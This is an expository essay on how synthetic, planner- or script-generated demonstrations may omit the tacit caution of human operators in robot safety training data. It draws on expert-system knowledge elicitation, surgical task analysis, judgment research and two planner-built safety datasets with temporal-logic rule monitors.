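# What is lost when synthetic demonstrations replace human judgment in safety training data

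## Human and synthetic demonstrations in safety training

Developers use safety training to keep an AI system from causing harm. For a robot, harm can mean striking a person, spilling a hot drink or breaking what it handles. For a language model, it can mean giving dangerous instructions or bad medical advice. Both kinds of system learn partly from examples of good behaviour. People once supplied most of those examples, but computer programs now supply a growing share. The programs may leave out precautions that people take without thinking, which may make the trained system less safe.

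In robotics, the usual training example is a demonstration, a recording of a task as a sequence of observations and actions. The observations are mostly camera images and joint positions, and the actions are the commands sent to the motors. A synthetic demonstration comes from a script, a planner or a trained model rather than from a person doing the task. The system learns a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), an essay for general readers, describes a typical training step. The model receives the robot's state and camera images at one moment and predicts the next joint angles. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the robot did. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning.

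### What behaviour cloning copies

At each recorded moment, a policy gives a probability to every action open to it. Behaviour cloning trains the policy π to maximise the average of log π(a | o), the log-probability of the demonstrator's action a given the observation o. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, writes the same objective as a loss to minimise, with the history of observations and the task goal in place of the single observation. Because of the logarithm, the score falls steeply as the probability of the demonstrated action approaches zero. A probability of 0.5 scores about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 scores about −4.6.

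The objective has no term for harm or for the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose an operator uses a robot arm to carry a full glass of water across a table, and slows the arm for half a second as it passes a person's resting hand. In a 20-second recording with ten actions a second, the slowing fills 5 of 200 steps. A policy that gives those five actions a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5 loses only about 0.1 from its average score, so even a precaution that appears in the data can carry little weight in training.

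Other precautions are never recorded. If the operator moves a phone out of the way before pressing "record", the policy cannot copy that action. The operator may also react to something the sensors missed. For example, the operator might hear a chair scrape and slow down in half the recordings, but the robot has no microphone. The observations look the same whether or not the chair scraped, so the best the policy can do is slow down at random about half the time, regardless of the danger. The policy may still learn some caution elsewhere, such as from earlier training on other data, but it cannot learn it by copying these demonstrations.

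### Where demonstrations come from

Teleoperation is the main source of human demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely, through a matching "leader" arm, a virtual-reality controller or a joystick, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and actions. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, lists collections as large as AgiBot World Beta, which has a million recordings and nearly 3,000 hours. The robot can perform every recorded action, but, as Potter notes, operators often cannot feel the object in the gripper. Teleoperated data is therefore already an imperfect record of human care.

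A hand-written script replaces the operator with fixed stages: find the glass, choose a grasp, approach, close the gripper, carry, release. It contains the precautions its programmer thought to write. For the movement within each stage, scripts often use a motion planner, which computes a path from a model of the scene, usually under a rule such as "touch no obstacle". Ye and colleagues point out that conventional planning deals with geometry and does not by itself determine how to handle contact or recover from a mistake. A path that moves the glass past the hand at full speed, one centimetre away, satisfies the rule. A developer can set a wider margin, which the planner will then keep in every run.

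Engineers sometimes want to copy a machine's behaviour rather than a human's. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes policies that imitate an optimising controller, which solves a new optimisation problem at every step. The policy often runs much faster than the controller.

Some demonstrations are partly human and partly synthetic because a program adapts them from a few human recordings. MimicGen, a widely used program, cuts recordings into segments around each object, shifts the segments to fit new object positions, runs the result in simulation and keeps the runs that succeed. Gao and colleagues report that it turned roughly 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000, across 18 tasks. The adapted demonstrations can keep some of the human's way of moving, but how much depends on the method. Another program, DemoGen, keeps the human motion where the gripper meets the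 object but replans the travel in between, which in the glass example is the part that passes the hand.

Developers can also get the actions from another model, either by recording what an existing policy does or by having a language model write the controller. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent one short recording of a robot in its workspace. The agent rebuilt the task in simulation and wrote a program to perform it. A video model then made the simulated images look like real footage.

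### Why developers choose synthetic demonstrations

Potter thinks the biggest drawback of teleoperation is probably expense, because every hour of data requires a robot and a person to drive it. The work is also dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a robot operator who can spend an eight-hour working day pouring one cup of coffee.

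Zhang and colleagues put the average cost of synthetic data at $107 for the first hour on a task and $81 for each further hour. They estimated that teleoperation in North America costs about $290 an hour in labour alone, within a range of $190 to $520, and obtained a quote of $117 an hour for the full service in China. The North American and Chinese figures cover different things and rest on different evidence, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison is rough. Compared with the Chinese quote, synthetic data saves under a tenth for the first hour and about 30 per cent after that, though the first synthetic hour of towel folding cost more than the quote, at $132. The price argument for synthetic data is strong where wages are high or a developer wants many hours of one task, but weaker elsewhere.

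*SUN* (2026) valued operators' time at only $7.25 an hour and still found that machine-generated data cost no more than teleoperation after 16 to 57 demonstrations, depending on the task.

The difference in human time is much larger. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a teleoperated demonstration took about 48 seconds of an operator's time, including resetting the scene. The synthetic method needed about a minute of human time in total for 2,000 demonstrations, plus about 3.6 seconds of computing for each. Teleoperation can also require more than one person. The set-up in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) occupied two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. Price per demonstration is an incomplete comparison, since one synthetic demonstration may teach less than one human one. *DREAM* (2026) found that it did, but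 also found that synthetic demonstrations cost an order of magnitude less.

Another reason to use synthetic demonstrations for safety training is that collecting human ones can put people at risk. To record what a robot should do when a hand darts into its path, a teleoperation team has to put a hand there repeatedly. A simulator can stage the same event thousands of times without hurting anyone, and some developers now build whole safety datasets with planners in simulation.

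Developers still use human data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that one start-up pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work, and that the company says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories. Filming people is fast and needs no robot, but the video contains no robot actions, so developers have to infer them.

For language models, the counterpart to a robot recording is the preference label, a judgment that one of two model answers is better or safer. Developers collect many of these labels and train the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. A label contains even less information than a robot recording. An annotator may reject an answer because they vaguely sense that the person asking is in trouble, but the dataset records only which answer they chose. Here too, developers have begun to replace the person with another language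 model, which acts as an AI judge.

### Tacit caution

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to pick out a familiar face in a crowd. Tacit caution here means the precautions people take but would not list if asked for their rules. Some of these precautions cannot be put into words, and others are too obvious to mention. Engineers who interviewed specialists to build expert systems encountered both kinds.

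Demonstrations seem a good way to capture behaviour that is hard to specify. Gao and colleagues give the example of gripping a wet cup. A person who cannot say how much room to leave for a hand still leaves a distance that an observer can measure. For the arm with the full glass, caution consists of five things that an observer could look for in a recording.

| Part of caution | A careful person with the glass | What to measure |
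|---|---|---|
| Distance kept | Takes the glass wide of the hand | Smallest gap between the hand and the glass or arm |
| Speed and force | Slows near the hand; grips firmly without squeezing hard | Speed at each distance from the hand; grip force |
| Looking before acting | Checks where the hand is before lifting | Direction of gaze or camera before the arm moves |
| Recovering from slips | Lowers the glass to the table when it slides, and takes a new grip | Time from slip to correction, and what the correction was |
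| Stopping or asking | Stops when the hand moves into the path, or asks the person to move it | Stops and requests, and the events just before them |

Ordinary recordings cover these parts unevenly. Nearly all of them capture speed, because they include the robot's joint positions. They capture distance if the cameras can see the hand. Fewer than half of the real-robot datasets that Ye and colleagues tabulate include force, torque or touch. Very few record where the operator was looking, although one collection in their survey, GazeAct, does so for 12,000 demonstrations.

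Asking for help is the hardest behavior to copy, because a list of joint commands has no command for it. Developers usually add it as a separate mechanism. In ThriftyDAgger, one of the methods Gao and colleagues review, the robot requests human help when several versions of its policy disagree about what to do, or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low.

A programmer who thinks of the hand could script all five precautions, including a margin, a speed limit and a stopping rule. The worry is that synthetic demonstrations will leave out precautions nobody thought to write down.

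### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of synthetic data often argue as if one claim were at stake, when there are three.

The weakest claim is that synthetic demonstrations differ from human ones. To test it, a researcher records the same task from both sources, with the same robot and objects, and compares the measurements in the table. This requires no training. The measurements will almost certainly differ somewhere, but a difference alone is little evidence about safety.

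Attributing the difference to caution rather than noise requires separate evidence, because much of what human recordings contain has nothing to do with safety. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) mentions that teleoperation introduced an idle period at the start of its data, which a crude measure could mistake for an operator checking the surroundings. Slow movement may likewise come from an awkward controller. Researchers can separate caution from noise by varying the danger while keeping the equipment the same. If operators slow down for a full glass but not for an empty one, or leave more room for a hand than for a wooden block, that is evidence of caution, since an awkward controller would affect both cases equally.

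The claim that matters most in practice is that a system trained on synthetic demonstrations acts less safely, and it does not follow from the other two claims. A policy may fail to copy the caution in its human data, as the arithmetic of the five steps in 200 suggests, or a speed limit built into the robot may make up for what the synthetic data lacks. Synthetic data could even produce the safer policy, because a planner keeps its 20-centimetre margin on the last run of the day, when a tired operator may not. To settle the question, a researcher has to train two policies that differ only in the source of their demonstrations and then count harmful events.

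Task success is a poor measure of safety, because a robot can deliver the glass every time and still brush someone's hand every time. The share of all runs that violate the safety specification, the written list of conditions for a safe run, can also mislead, because a robot that fails to reach the glass can't spill it. The engaged violation rate avoids this problem by counting only runs in which the robot touches a task object, but it still depends on the specification. If the specification covers only contact, a run in which a full glass passes a centimetre from someone's fingers counts as safe, and the test omits the same precaution as the training data.

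## What experts leave out when they state their rules

A script that moves a robot arm is a list of rules someone stated in advance, so the worry about scripted demonstrations is partly about how well people state rules. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to reach the decisions the specialist would. Most of these systems gave diagnoses or advice and very few controlled movement, but their builders learned how much careful people leave out when they state their rules, and how much of it engineers can recover by asking better questions.

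### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The builders called themselves knowledge engineers. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described their work as applying AI methods to hard problems that require an expert's knowledge, and counted acquiring that knowledge among the main technical issues. A knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, wrote the answers as if–then rules, ran the rules on cases, and went back to the expert when the program got a case wrong.

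Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* includes part of an interview in which an engineer questions a geologist to get rules for a program. The geologist looked first at grain size, because coarse crystals mean that a rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The engineer could turn that into the rule that if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic, meaning it formed at depth. The geologist mentioned glasses only when the engineer asked whether there were alternatives to coarse and fine. Glasses cool too fast to show any structure, and without that question the program would have had no rule for them.

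Testing caught some of these gaps. *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* (Nwana, Paton and colleagues, 1991) reviews TEIRESIAS, a tool that helped an expert find the missing information after a program had reached a wrong answer. This works only if somebody runs a case that exposes the gap.

The process was slow, and a textbook from the early 1980s, quoted in Gaines and Shaw's *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*, called knowledge acquisition "a bottleneck in the construction of expert systems". Nwana and colleagues trace the metaphor to Feigenbaum's principle that the amount of knowledge in a system limits how well it performs. The textbook's explanation was poor communication, since the engineer knows little about the subject and the words an expert uses with a novice are often too crude for solving problems. Shadbolt adds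 a cause closer to tacit caution, that expertise can become so routine that experts no longer know what they do or why.

In a 1989 British survey, which Nwana and colleagues cite, developers said that getting knowledge out of experts was not in itself a problem, and that the hard part was making sense of it afterwards. This is weak evidence that the knowledge was complete, because developers who could see that their notes were a mess still had no way to see a rule that nobody had mentioned.

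### Ways of asking

Interviews were the usual starting point. Shadbolt recommends a fixed set of questions. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns a remark into a rule, and asking "When would you do that?" shows how general the rule is. Asking what would happen if some condition did not hold brings out rules for other situations, and asking for an unusual case brings out rare ones. Someone describing how to carry a glass across a table might list the grasp, the lift and the release, and think of a hand in the way only when asked about unusual cases.

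Interviews capture only what experts can put into words, and some of what they capture is untrue. Shadbolt writes that experts commonly give engineers a perfectly good decision but a spurious account of how they reached it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, had given reasons to expect this. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered. In another study, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained their answer by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson concluded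 that people often explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. These results mean that a confident explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is complete. They do not show that experts are usually wrong about their reasons, because the choices were trivial and the influences on them were hidden.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that accuracy depends on what people have to report and when. People can say what they are attending to while they work, but may have to guess if asked afterwards why they did something. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert therefore speaks their thoughts while solving a problem, and the researcher works out the rules from the transcript. Ericsson and Simon held that simply thinking aloud may slow people down without much changing the course of their thinking, whereas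 having to give reasons can change it. By their own account, the method misses steps so practised that they no longer need attention, and many precautions are probably like that. Engineers can partly get round this by having a second expert comment on what the first is doing, or by playing back a video and asking the expert about it.

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues set out in 1989, focuses on unusual cases. The interviewer asks about a real incident that tested the expert's skill, often a near miss, and builds a timeline of it. For each decision, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what else they might have done, and what a novice would have got wrong.

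In Klein's best-known example, from *Sources of Power* (1998), a fire crew was in a living room, hosing what seemed a simple kitchen fire. Their lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant at first credited extrasensory perception, but questioning brought out the cues: the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, the fire was too quiet, and water had not affected it as it should. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* mentions that researchers have also used the method with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some of these nurses could tell that an infant was developing an infection before laboratory tests detected it. They could not at first explain how, but the interviews produced a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared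 in the medical literature.

Without such interviews, a script would probably omit both the fire officer's rule and the nurses'. But the stories also show that when a patient interviewer asks about a specific incident, experts can explain much caution that seems inexpressible. The stories are limited because researchers choose incidents in which the expert turned out to be right, and false alarms, such as a lieutenant evacuating a safe building, are less memorable.

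### Steps that surgeons omit

Researchers need a full list of a task's steps to measure how much experts leave out when they describe it. Surgical educators have built such lists through cognitive task analysis, a method of structured interviews.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible scope. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. The researchers then held structured interviews about the film. These yielded 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions, and the researchers checked the teaching transcripts against both.

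The surgeons mentioned 61, 46 and 50 per cent of the steps. When the researchers gave credit only for explaining how to do a step, the scores fell to 50, 30 and 26 per cent. The scores for decisions were 43, 25 and 38 per cent.

Many of the decisions on the list are precautions, such as judging whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, whether the scope is having trouble getting through, and how hard one can push without causing harm. Sullivan and colleagues report only totals, which don't show whether the surgeons left out precautions more often than other decisions. The list also came from the same three surgeons, and a single analyst conducted the interviews. A different list would give different percentages. If the surgeons failed to mention a precaution even under questioning, it is missing from the list, and the study undercounts what they left out.

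*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, a procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three other surgeons helped build the list of steps, so it depended less on the surgeons being studied. While teaching, those surgeons left out an average of 51 per cent of 27 action steps and 73 per cent of 5 decision steps. In the interviews that followed, they described 44 per cent of all 46 steps unprompted and 66 per cent with prompting, which still left out about a third.

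In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) studied how ten trauma surgeons described an emergency shunt procedure for the femoral artery. Those who described it unaided omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. Surgeons who made heavy use of the available instruments and visual aids described the steps more fully, so acting out the procedure seems to help surgeons recall some of what they leave out when they only describe it. The comparison with structured interviewing is the weakest part of the study because only one surgeon was interviewed that way.

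These samples are too small to support a general figure like the 70 per cent that *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives for medical experts. But in all of them, good teachers who were trying to be complete left out a large share of their decisions. The omissions also seem to matter to learners. The same article cites a meta-analysis in which people taught from cognitive task analysis did better than those taught in other ways by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

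### Learning from cases: soybeans and pilots

If experts state their rules badly, an engineer can instead collect their decisions and have a program find the rules. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases in a 1980 paper. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes both sets of rules and the test results.

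The stated rules came from plant pathologists, who described how they made each diagnosis and separated the crucial signs from the confirmatory ones. A typical rule scored a plant as 0.8 times the share of crucial signs present plus 0.2 times the share of confirmatory signs present. A plant with all three crucial signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory signs scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The other set came from a program that derived its own rules from several hundred cases plant pathologists had diagnosed.

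The researchers then tried both sets of rules on 340 cases. The experts' stated rules put the correct disease first in 71.8 per cent of cases, and the rules derived from examples did so in 97.6 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, from 1976, the figures were 83 per cent and more than 99 per cent, according to Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction*.

The gap nearly closes if the right disease only has to be among the diagnoses offered. PLANT/ds, the advisory program, gave between two and three possible diagnoses per case on average, and these included the right one 96.9 per cent of the time with the stated rules and 100 per cent with the derived ones. So the pathologists had usually named signs that pointed to the right disease, but they were much worse at saying how to weigh those signs against one another when several diseases were possible.

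Some of the stated rules may have been wrong. Marion Edwards, who re-analysed an archived version of the data in the early 1990s, found that the stated rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, while all ten archived cases had above-normal rainfall. In notes that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, she also wrote that the archived data differed from the data in the original paper and that she could not reproduce the paper's results by hand. Resolving contradictions in the data raised the stated rules' average score only from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent, so bad data are probably not the main explanation for the gap. Even so, the headline figures include errors from wrong conditions, such as the rainfall one, as well as from forgotten ones.

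The derived rules had a weakness that the test could not show. One of the two alternative conditions for purple seed stain required normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. It did not require the seeds to be purple, although a pathologist would have looked at the colour. The condition was good enough for the diseases in the study, but a new disease that damaged seeds without shrinking them would also have met it.

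Critics of the method asked why experts who cannot explain their expertise should be any better at choosing a good set of examples. Bratko and Michie replied that experts regularly are better at this, and cited the soybean result. They also disclosed that Michie was a director of a company selling software of this kind. The critics' objection applies to robot demonstrations too, because an operator has to decide which situations to record.

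Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Donald Michie extended the idea from diagnosis to movement in *Learning to Fly* (1992), an early study of behaviour cloning. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulated Cessna, from take-off to landing. The simulator logged the state of the aircraft whenever the pilot changed a control. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages, and for each stage a program learned separate decision trees for the elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps. They kept each pilot's data separate because the pilots flew differently. The resulting autopilots could complete the flight and land, although no pilot had stated a rule for moving the stick. The researchers had still specified a good deal themselves, including the stages and the measurements the program could use.

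Cloned controllers sometimes did better than the people they copied. Bratko (1997) reviewed experiments in pole balancing, flying, crane driving and electrical machining, and reported successful clones in all four fields. Researchers in each field had also occasionally seen a "clean-up effect", in which the clone outperforms its trainer. For example, a clone of a pilot in a simulated F-16 kept the aircraft under tighter control than the pilot had. Learning from many similar moments averages out a person's twitches and lapses. But Bratko also found that the clones typically lacked robustness, so a clone that flew more smoothly than its trainer in familiar conditions could still fail in unfamiliar ones.

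### When simple formulas beat the expert

Psychologists had found something like the clean-up effect in human judgment decades earlier. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, that predicted the psychologist's own judgments. The formula usually matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did. Robyn Dawes called the procedure bootstrapping, and people now often call it judgmental bootstrapping to distinguish it from a statistical method of the same name.

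In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes collected several such comparisons. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The "random" formulas weighted each cue in the right direction but by a random amount.

| Judgment | Human judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
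|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from test profiles | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Even formulas with random weights did better than the judges, and equal weights did better still. The experts mainly contributed the choice of cues and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. A script with rough numbers may therefore work well, provided it responds to the right cues.

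Psychologists use what they call the lens model equation to explain why the formula wins. If r is the correlation between a judge's decisions and the outcomes, then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, Rₛ how well a linear formula predicts the judge's decisions, and G how closely the two formulas agree. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. Used alone, the judge's formula predicts the outcome with an accuracy of G·Rₑ. It omits the part of the judge's decisions that it fails to predict, which includes the effects of fatigue and slips but also any insight that a weighted sum of the cues cannot express.

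If C is zero, the judge's departures from the formula are pure noise, and the formula is more accurate than the judge. In Goldberg's study, G·Rₑ averaged 0.31. Assuming an Rₛ of 0.8, judges with a C of zero would have scored about 0.25. They scored 0.28, so on that assumption their departures contained some real information, but not enough to offset the noise. Tacit caution, where it helps, would be part of that information.

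Goldberg's psychologists saw only the test scores that the formula used, so they had no chance to notice anything unusual about a patient. The Oregon admissions committee had more information, including letters of recommendation, and still did worse than a formula with three cues, so extra information does not always improve a judge's decisions.

The most optimistic account of experts stating their rules comes from industry. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff writes that a confident, willing and well-prompted expert "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". The paper describes an exercise in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions, and found by the end that they could agree on draft rules. D'Agapeyeff's company, Expertech, sold tools for building such systems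 and had experience of some 2,000 sets of rules, including an application with about 3,000 rules that advised a Finnish bank on loans to farmers.

The company had an interest in saying so, but it had wide experience, which contradicts the idea that experts are generally unable to explain themselves. The drafts were also "far from complete", and they tended to omit the checks people make on their own solutions. D'Agapeyeff says that people have many such checks, which are "often subtle and not routinely volunteered". General practitioners seemed to reach a first diagnosis from surprisingly few rules and then use many more to check it. Experts sometimes revealed their checks when they tested a prototype on many combinations of data, because a wrong answer could prompt them to state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. So even D'Agapeyeff, an enthusiast for stated rules,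 found that experts volunteer solutions more readily than checks, and precautions are mostly checks.

### The broken-leg case

Paul Meehl, who began the modern comparison of experts with formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), gave an example of when to ignore the formula. Suppose a formula based on age, academic subject and introversion gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs, and never will if its builder looks only at ordinary evenings, because broken legs are too rare to affect the average.

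Separating routine cases from rare ones reconciles most of the evidence. In routine cases the same few cues matter every time, and a formula that weighs them consistently beats a person who does not. A person does better in rare cases that depend on a cue nobody listed. Studies that average over hundreds of routine cases will hardly detect that advantage, even where it is real.

People also see exceptions where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could overrule it. The clinicians generally did worse than if they had always accepted the formula's answer, because they found too many exceptions.

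That finding counts against human judgment when both kinds of error matter equally, as they do in a study of prediction. In safety they rarely do. Suppose a person carries a hot drink across a table a thousand times, slows down needlessly on fifty trips, and slows down rightly on the one trip when a hand moves into the way. By the standard of the prediction studies, a script with no rule for hands does better, with one error to the person's fifty, but its one error may spill the drink on somebody. The person's fifty errors add half a second each, or 25 seconds in total.

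### From stated rules to scripted demonstrations

Like the surgeon describing a colonoscopy, a programmer writing a script should expect to leave things out. The surgical percentages do not transfer directly, because programmers run their scripts. If a script omits closing the gripper, it fails on the first attempt and the programmer fixes it. But a script that doesn't slow the robot near a hand still delivers the glass, so it looks finished. Testing for task success therefore catches missing steps faster than missing precautions, and the omissions that remain are likely to be the ones that matter for safety.

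The remedies transfer better. A developer can ask experienced operators about near misses before writing the script, and can simulate it in far more combinations of circumstances than a knowledge engineer could have tried by hand. But a simulator contains only the events somebody thought to include, so if nobody modelled a child running up to the table, no number of runs will reveal that the script has no rule for one. Some precautions need no expert, because an engineer can calculate a stopping distance from the arm's speed and brakes, probably more accurately than an operator could judge it.

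Unlike an expert stating rules, a human demonstrator doesn't have to explain what they do. A surgeon who never mentions how hard to push presumably still judges it during the procedure, and a recording of the force would contain the result. The omissions in experts' stated rules are therefore evidence against scripts, but little evidence against human demonstrations. This doesn't prove that human demonstrations contain the missing caution. If an operator records thirty trips across an empty table, the recordings show nothing about how to move near someone's hands. Sammut's pilots likewise flew one plan thirty times, so they could show only the skills that plan required.

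A safety specification is also a list of stated rules, so if the same people write both it and the script, a precaution they forget in one is likely to be missing from the other.

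## How planner-generated safety datasets are made and filtered

In 2026, two research groups published large sets of robot demonstrations for safety training in which a motion planner moved the arm. Both groups wanted to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Both checked their demonstrations against a safety specification. People still decided how the robot should grip each object and which rules it had to obey, but they no longer performed the movements.

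### Key poses and a planner

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Four groups are physical: gripping objects in a safe place, working alongside a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object in mid-air. The fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The training data covers the 40 tasks in the two easier levels of the physical groups, and the hardest level is kept for testing.

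An operator first marks a few key gripper poses, such as just before the grasp, at the grasp, just before placement and at placement. The operator sets these poses relative to the object being handled, so they still work when the object is elsewhere on the table. The program makes five variants of each pose and picks one at random for each stage. With four stages, that gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations.

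The program also randomises the scene, including the layout, the robot's starting position, the lighting, the surface textures and the camera angle. A planner called cuRobo then computes a path through the chosen poses, subject to the condition

A(x(t)) ∩ O = ∅ for every time t from start to finish.

Here x(t) is the pose at time t, A(x(t)) is the space filled by the robot and anything it holds, and O is the space filled by obstacles. The condition requires that A(x(t)) and O never overlap. It sets no minimum distance and no speed limit.

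Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidate runs for each of the 40 tasks, or 20,000 in all. Human screeners checked that each run was a valid example of its task and met the safety constraints, which cover forbidden contact and the force of the gripper on delicate objects. They kept 19,664 runs, rejecting about 1.7 per cent, and did not edit the paths.

In the group's own comparison, teleoperation took 7.4 minutes of human effort per task and key poses took 1.8 minutes. The 1.8 minutes probably excludes screening, because watching 500 candidates for five seconds each would take more than 40 minutes. The larger saving is that one set of key poses yields as many demonstrations as the developer wants, while each teleoperated run yields one.

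The same comparison describes collision avoidance as "planner-enforced" for the new method and "human-dependent" for teleoperation, but the group did not measure how often operators hit things. It also lists the planner's consistency as an advantage over the "high variance" of human operators. Consistency is an advantage for many purposes, but some of the variance may come from operators adjusting to danger.

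### Grasps, templates and a rule monitor

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, automated the screening as well. Their 200 simulated household tasks fall into six families:

| Family | Task | What the specification forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Take an object from a crowded table | Toppling or dropping anything; spilling liquid |
| Cabinet | Put an object in a drawer | Toppling or dropping the object or the obstacle |
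| Stack | Take an object from a stack | Toppling or dropping anything |
| Lid | Cap a container and move it | Lifting it before the lid is on; dropping it |
| Jar | Close a hinged jar and move it | Lifting it before it is closed; toppling or dropping it |
| Dusty | Wipe a dirty container, then pour food in | Touching or dropping the food |

The pipeline starts from a database of grasps. Annotators placed 1,547 gripper poses by hand on 3D models of 221 objects, then tested them in simulation and discarded those that failed to hold or lift the object. For each family, the developers also wrote a motion template, an ordered list of movements. The Clutter template has a single grasp and placement, while the Cabinet template has four phases: the robot moves an object out of the way, opens the drawer, puts the target inside and closes the drawer.

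Peng and colleagues used templates because planning a whole task at once often produced motion that was "feasible but unnatural". The data therefore reflects a developer's sense of how the task should look, but only as a sequence of movements.

To make one demonstration, the program picks a grasp, an approach and a lifting height at random. CuRobo plans the movements through open space, and simpler routines handle the straight-line ones. The simulator runs the plan, and a safety monitor checks each step. The program keeps the run only if the robot completes the task and breaks no rule. It collected 40 such runs for every task, or 8,000 in total.

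The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events. The rule for the Lid family is

(on(container, table) W on(lid, container)) ∧ G ¬dropped(container).

W stands for "weak until", G for "always", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". In words, the container must stay on the table until its lid is on, and the robot must never drop it. "Weak" means the lid never has to go on, so a robot that leaves the container alone breaks no rule. With the ordinary "until", an idle robot would count as unsafe.

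Before the run, software translates the rule into a monitor with a fixed set of states. The first half of the Lid rule needs only three: waiting, satisfied and violated. The monitor starts in "waiting". If the lid goes on, the monitor moves to "satisfied", and the robot may then lift the container. If the container leaves the table first, the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there, even if the robot adds the lid a second later. The monitor works without a human or AI judge and identifies the exact step at which the robot broke the rule.

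Each term in a rule also needs a numerical definition, and some definitions are loose. An object in the Clutter or Cabinet family counts as upright until it tilts more than 45 degrees, although the limit for containers of liquid is 15 degrees. Liquid counts as spilled only when more than 15 per cent of it leaves its container, so a run that spills a tenth of a glass of water can pass. An object counts as dropped only if it ends up near the floor, so a run breaks no rule if the gripper lets go of a cup above the table and the cup lands upright.

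Other developers can apply such rules to tasks they did not design. *SafeManip* (2026) provides reusable temporal-logic templates, including one for cross-contamination, and applies them to two existing collections of robot tasks.

### Where human judgment still enters

| Decision | Cui and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards to include | People | People |
| Safety rules and thresholds | People | People |
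| Where to grip | Operator, through key poses | Annotators, through the grasp database |
| Order of movements | Operator, through key poses | Developers, through templates |
| Variation between scenes | Program, within ranges people set | Program, within ranges people set |
| Path between poses | Planner | Planner and straight-line routines |
| Which runs to keep | People, checking stated constraints | Monitor |

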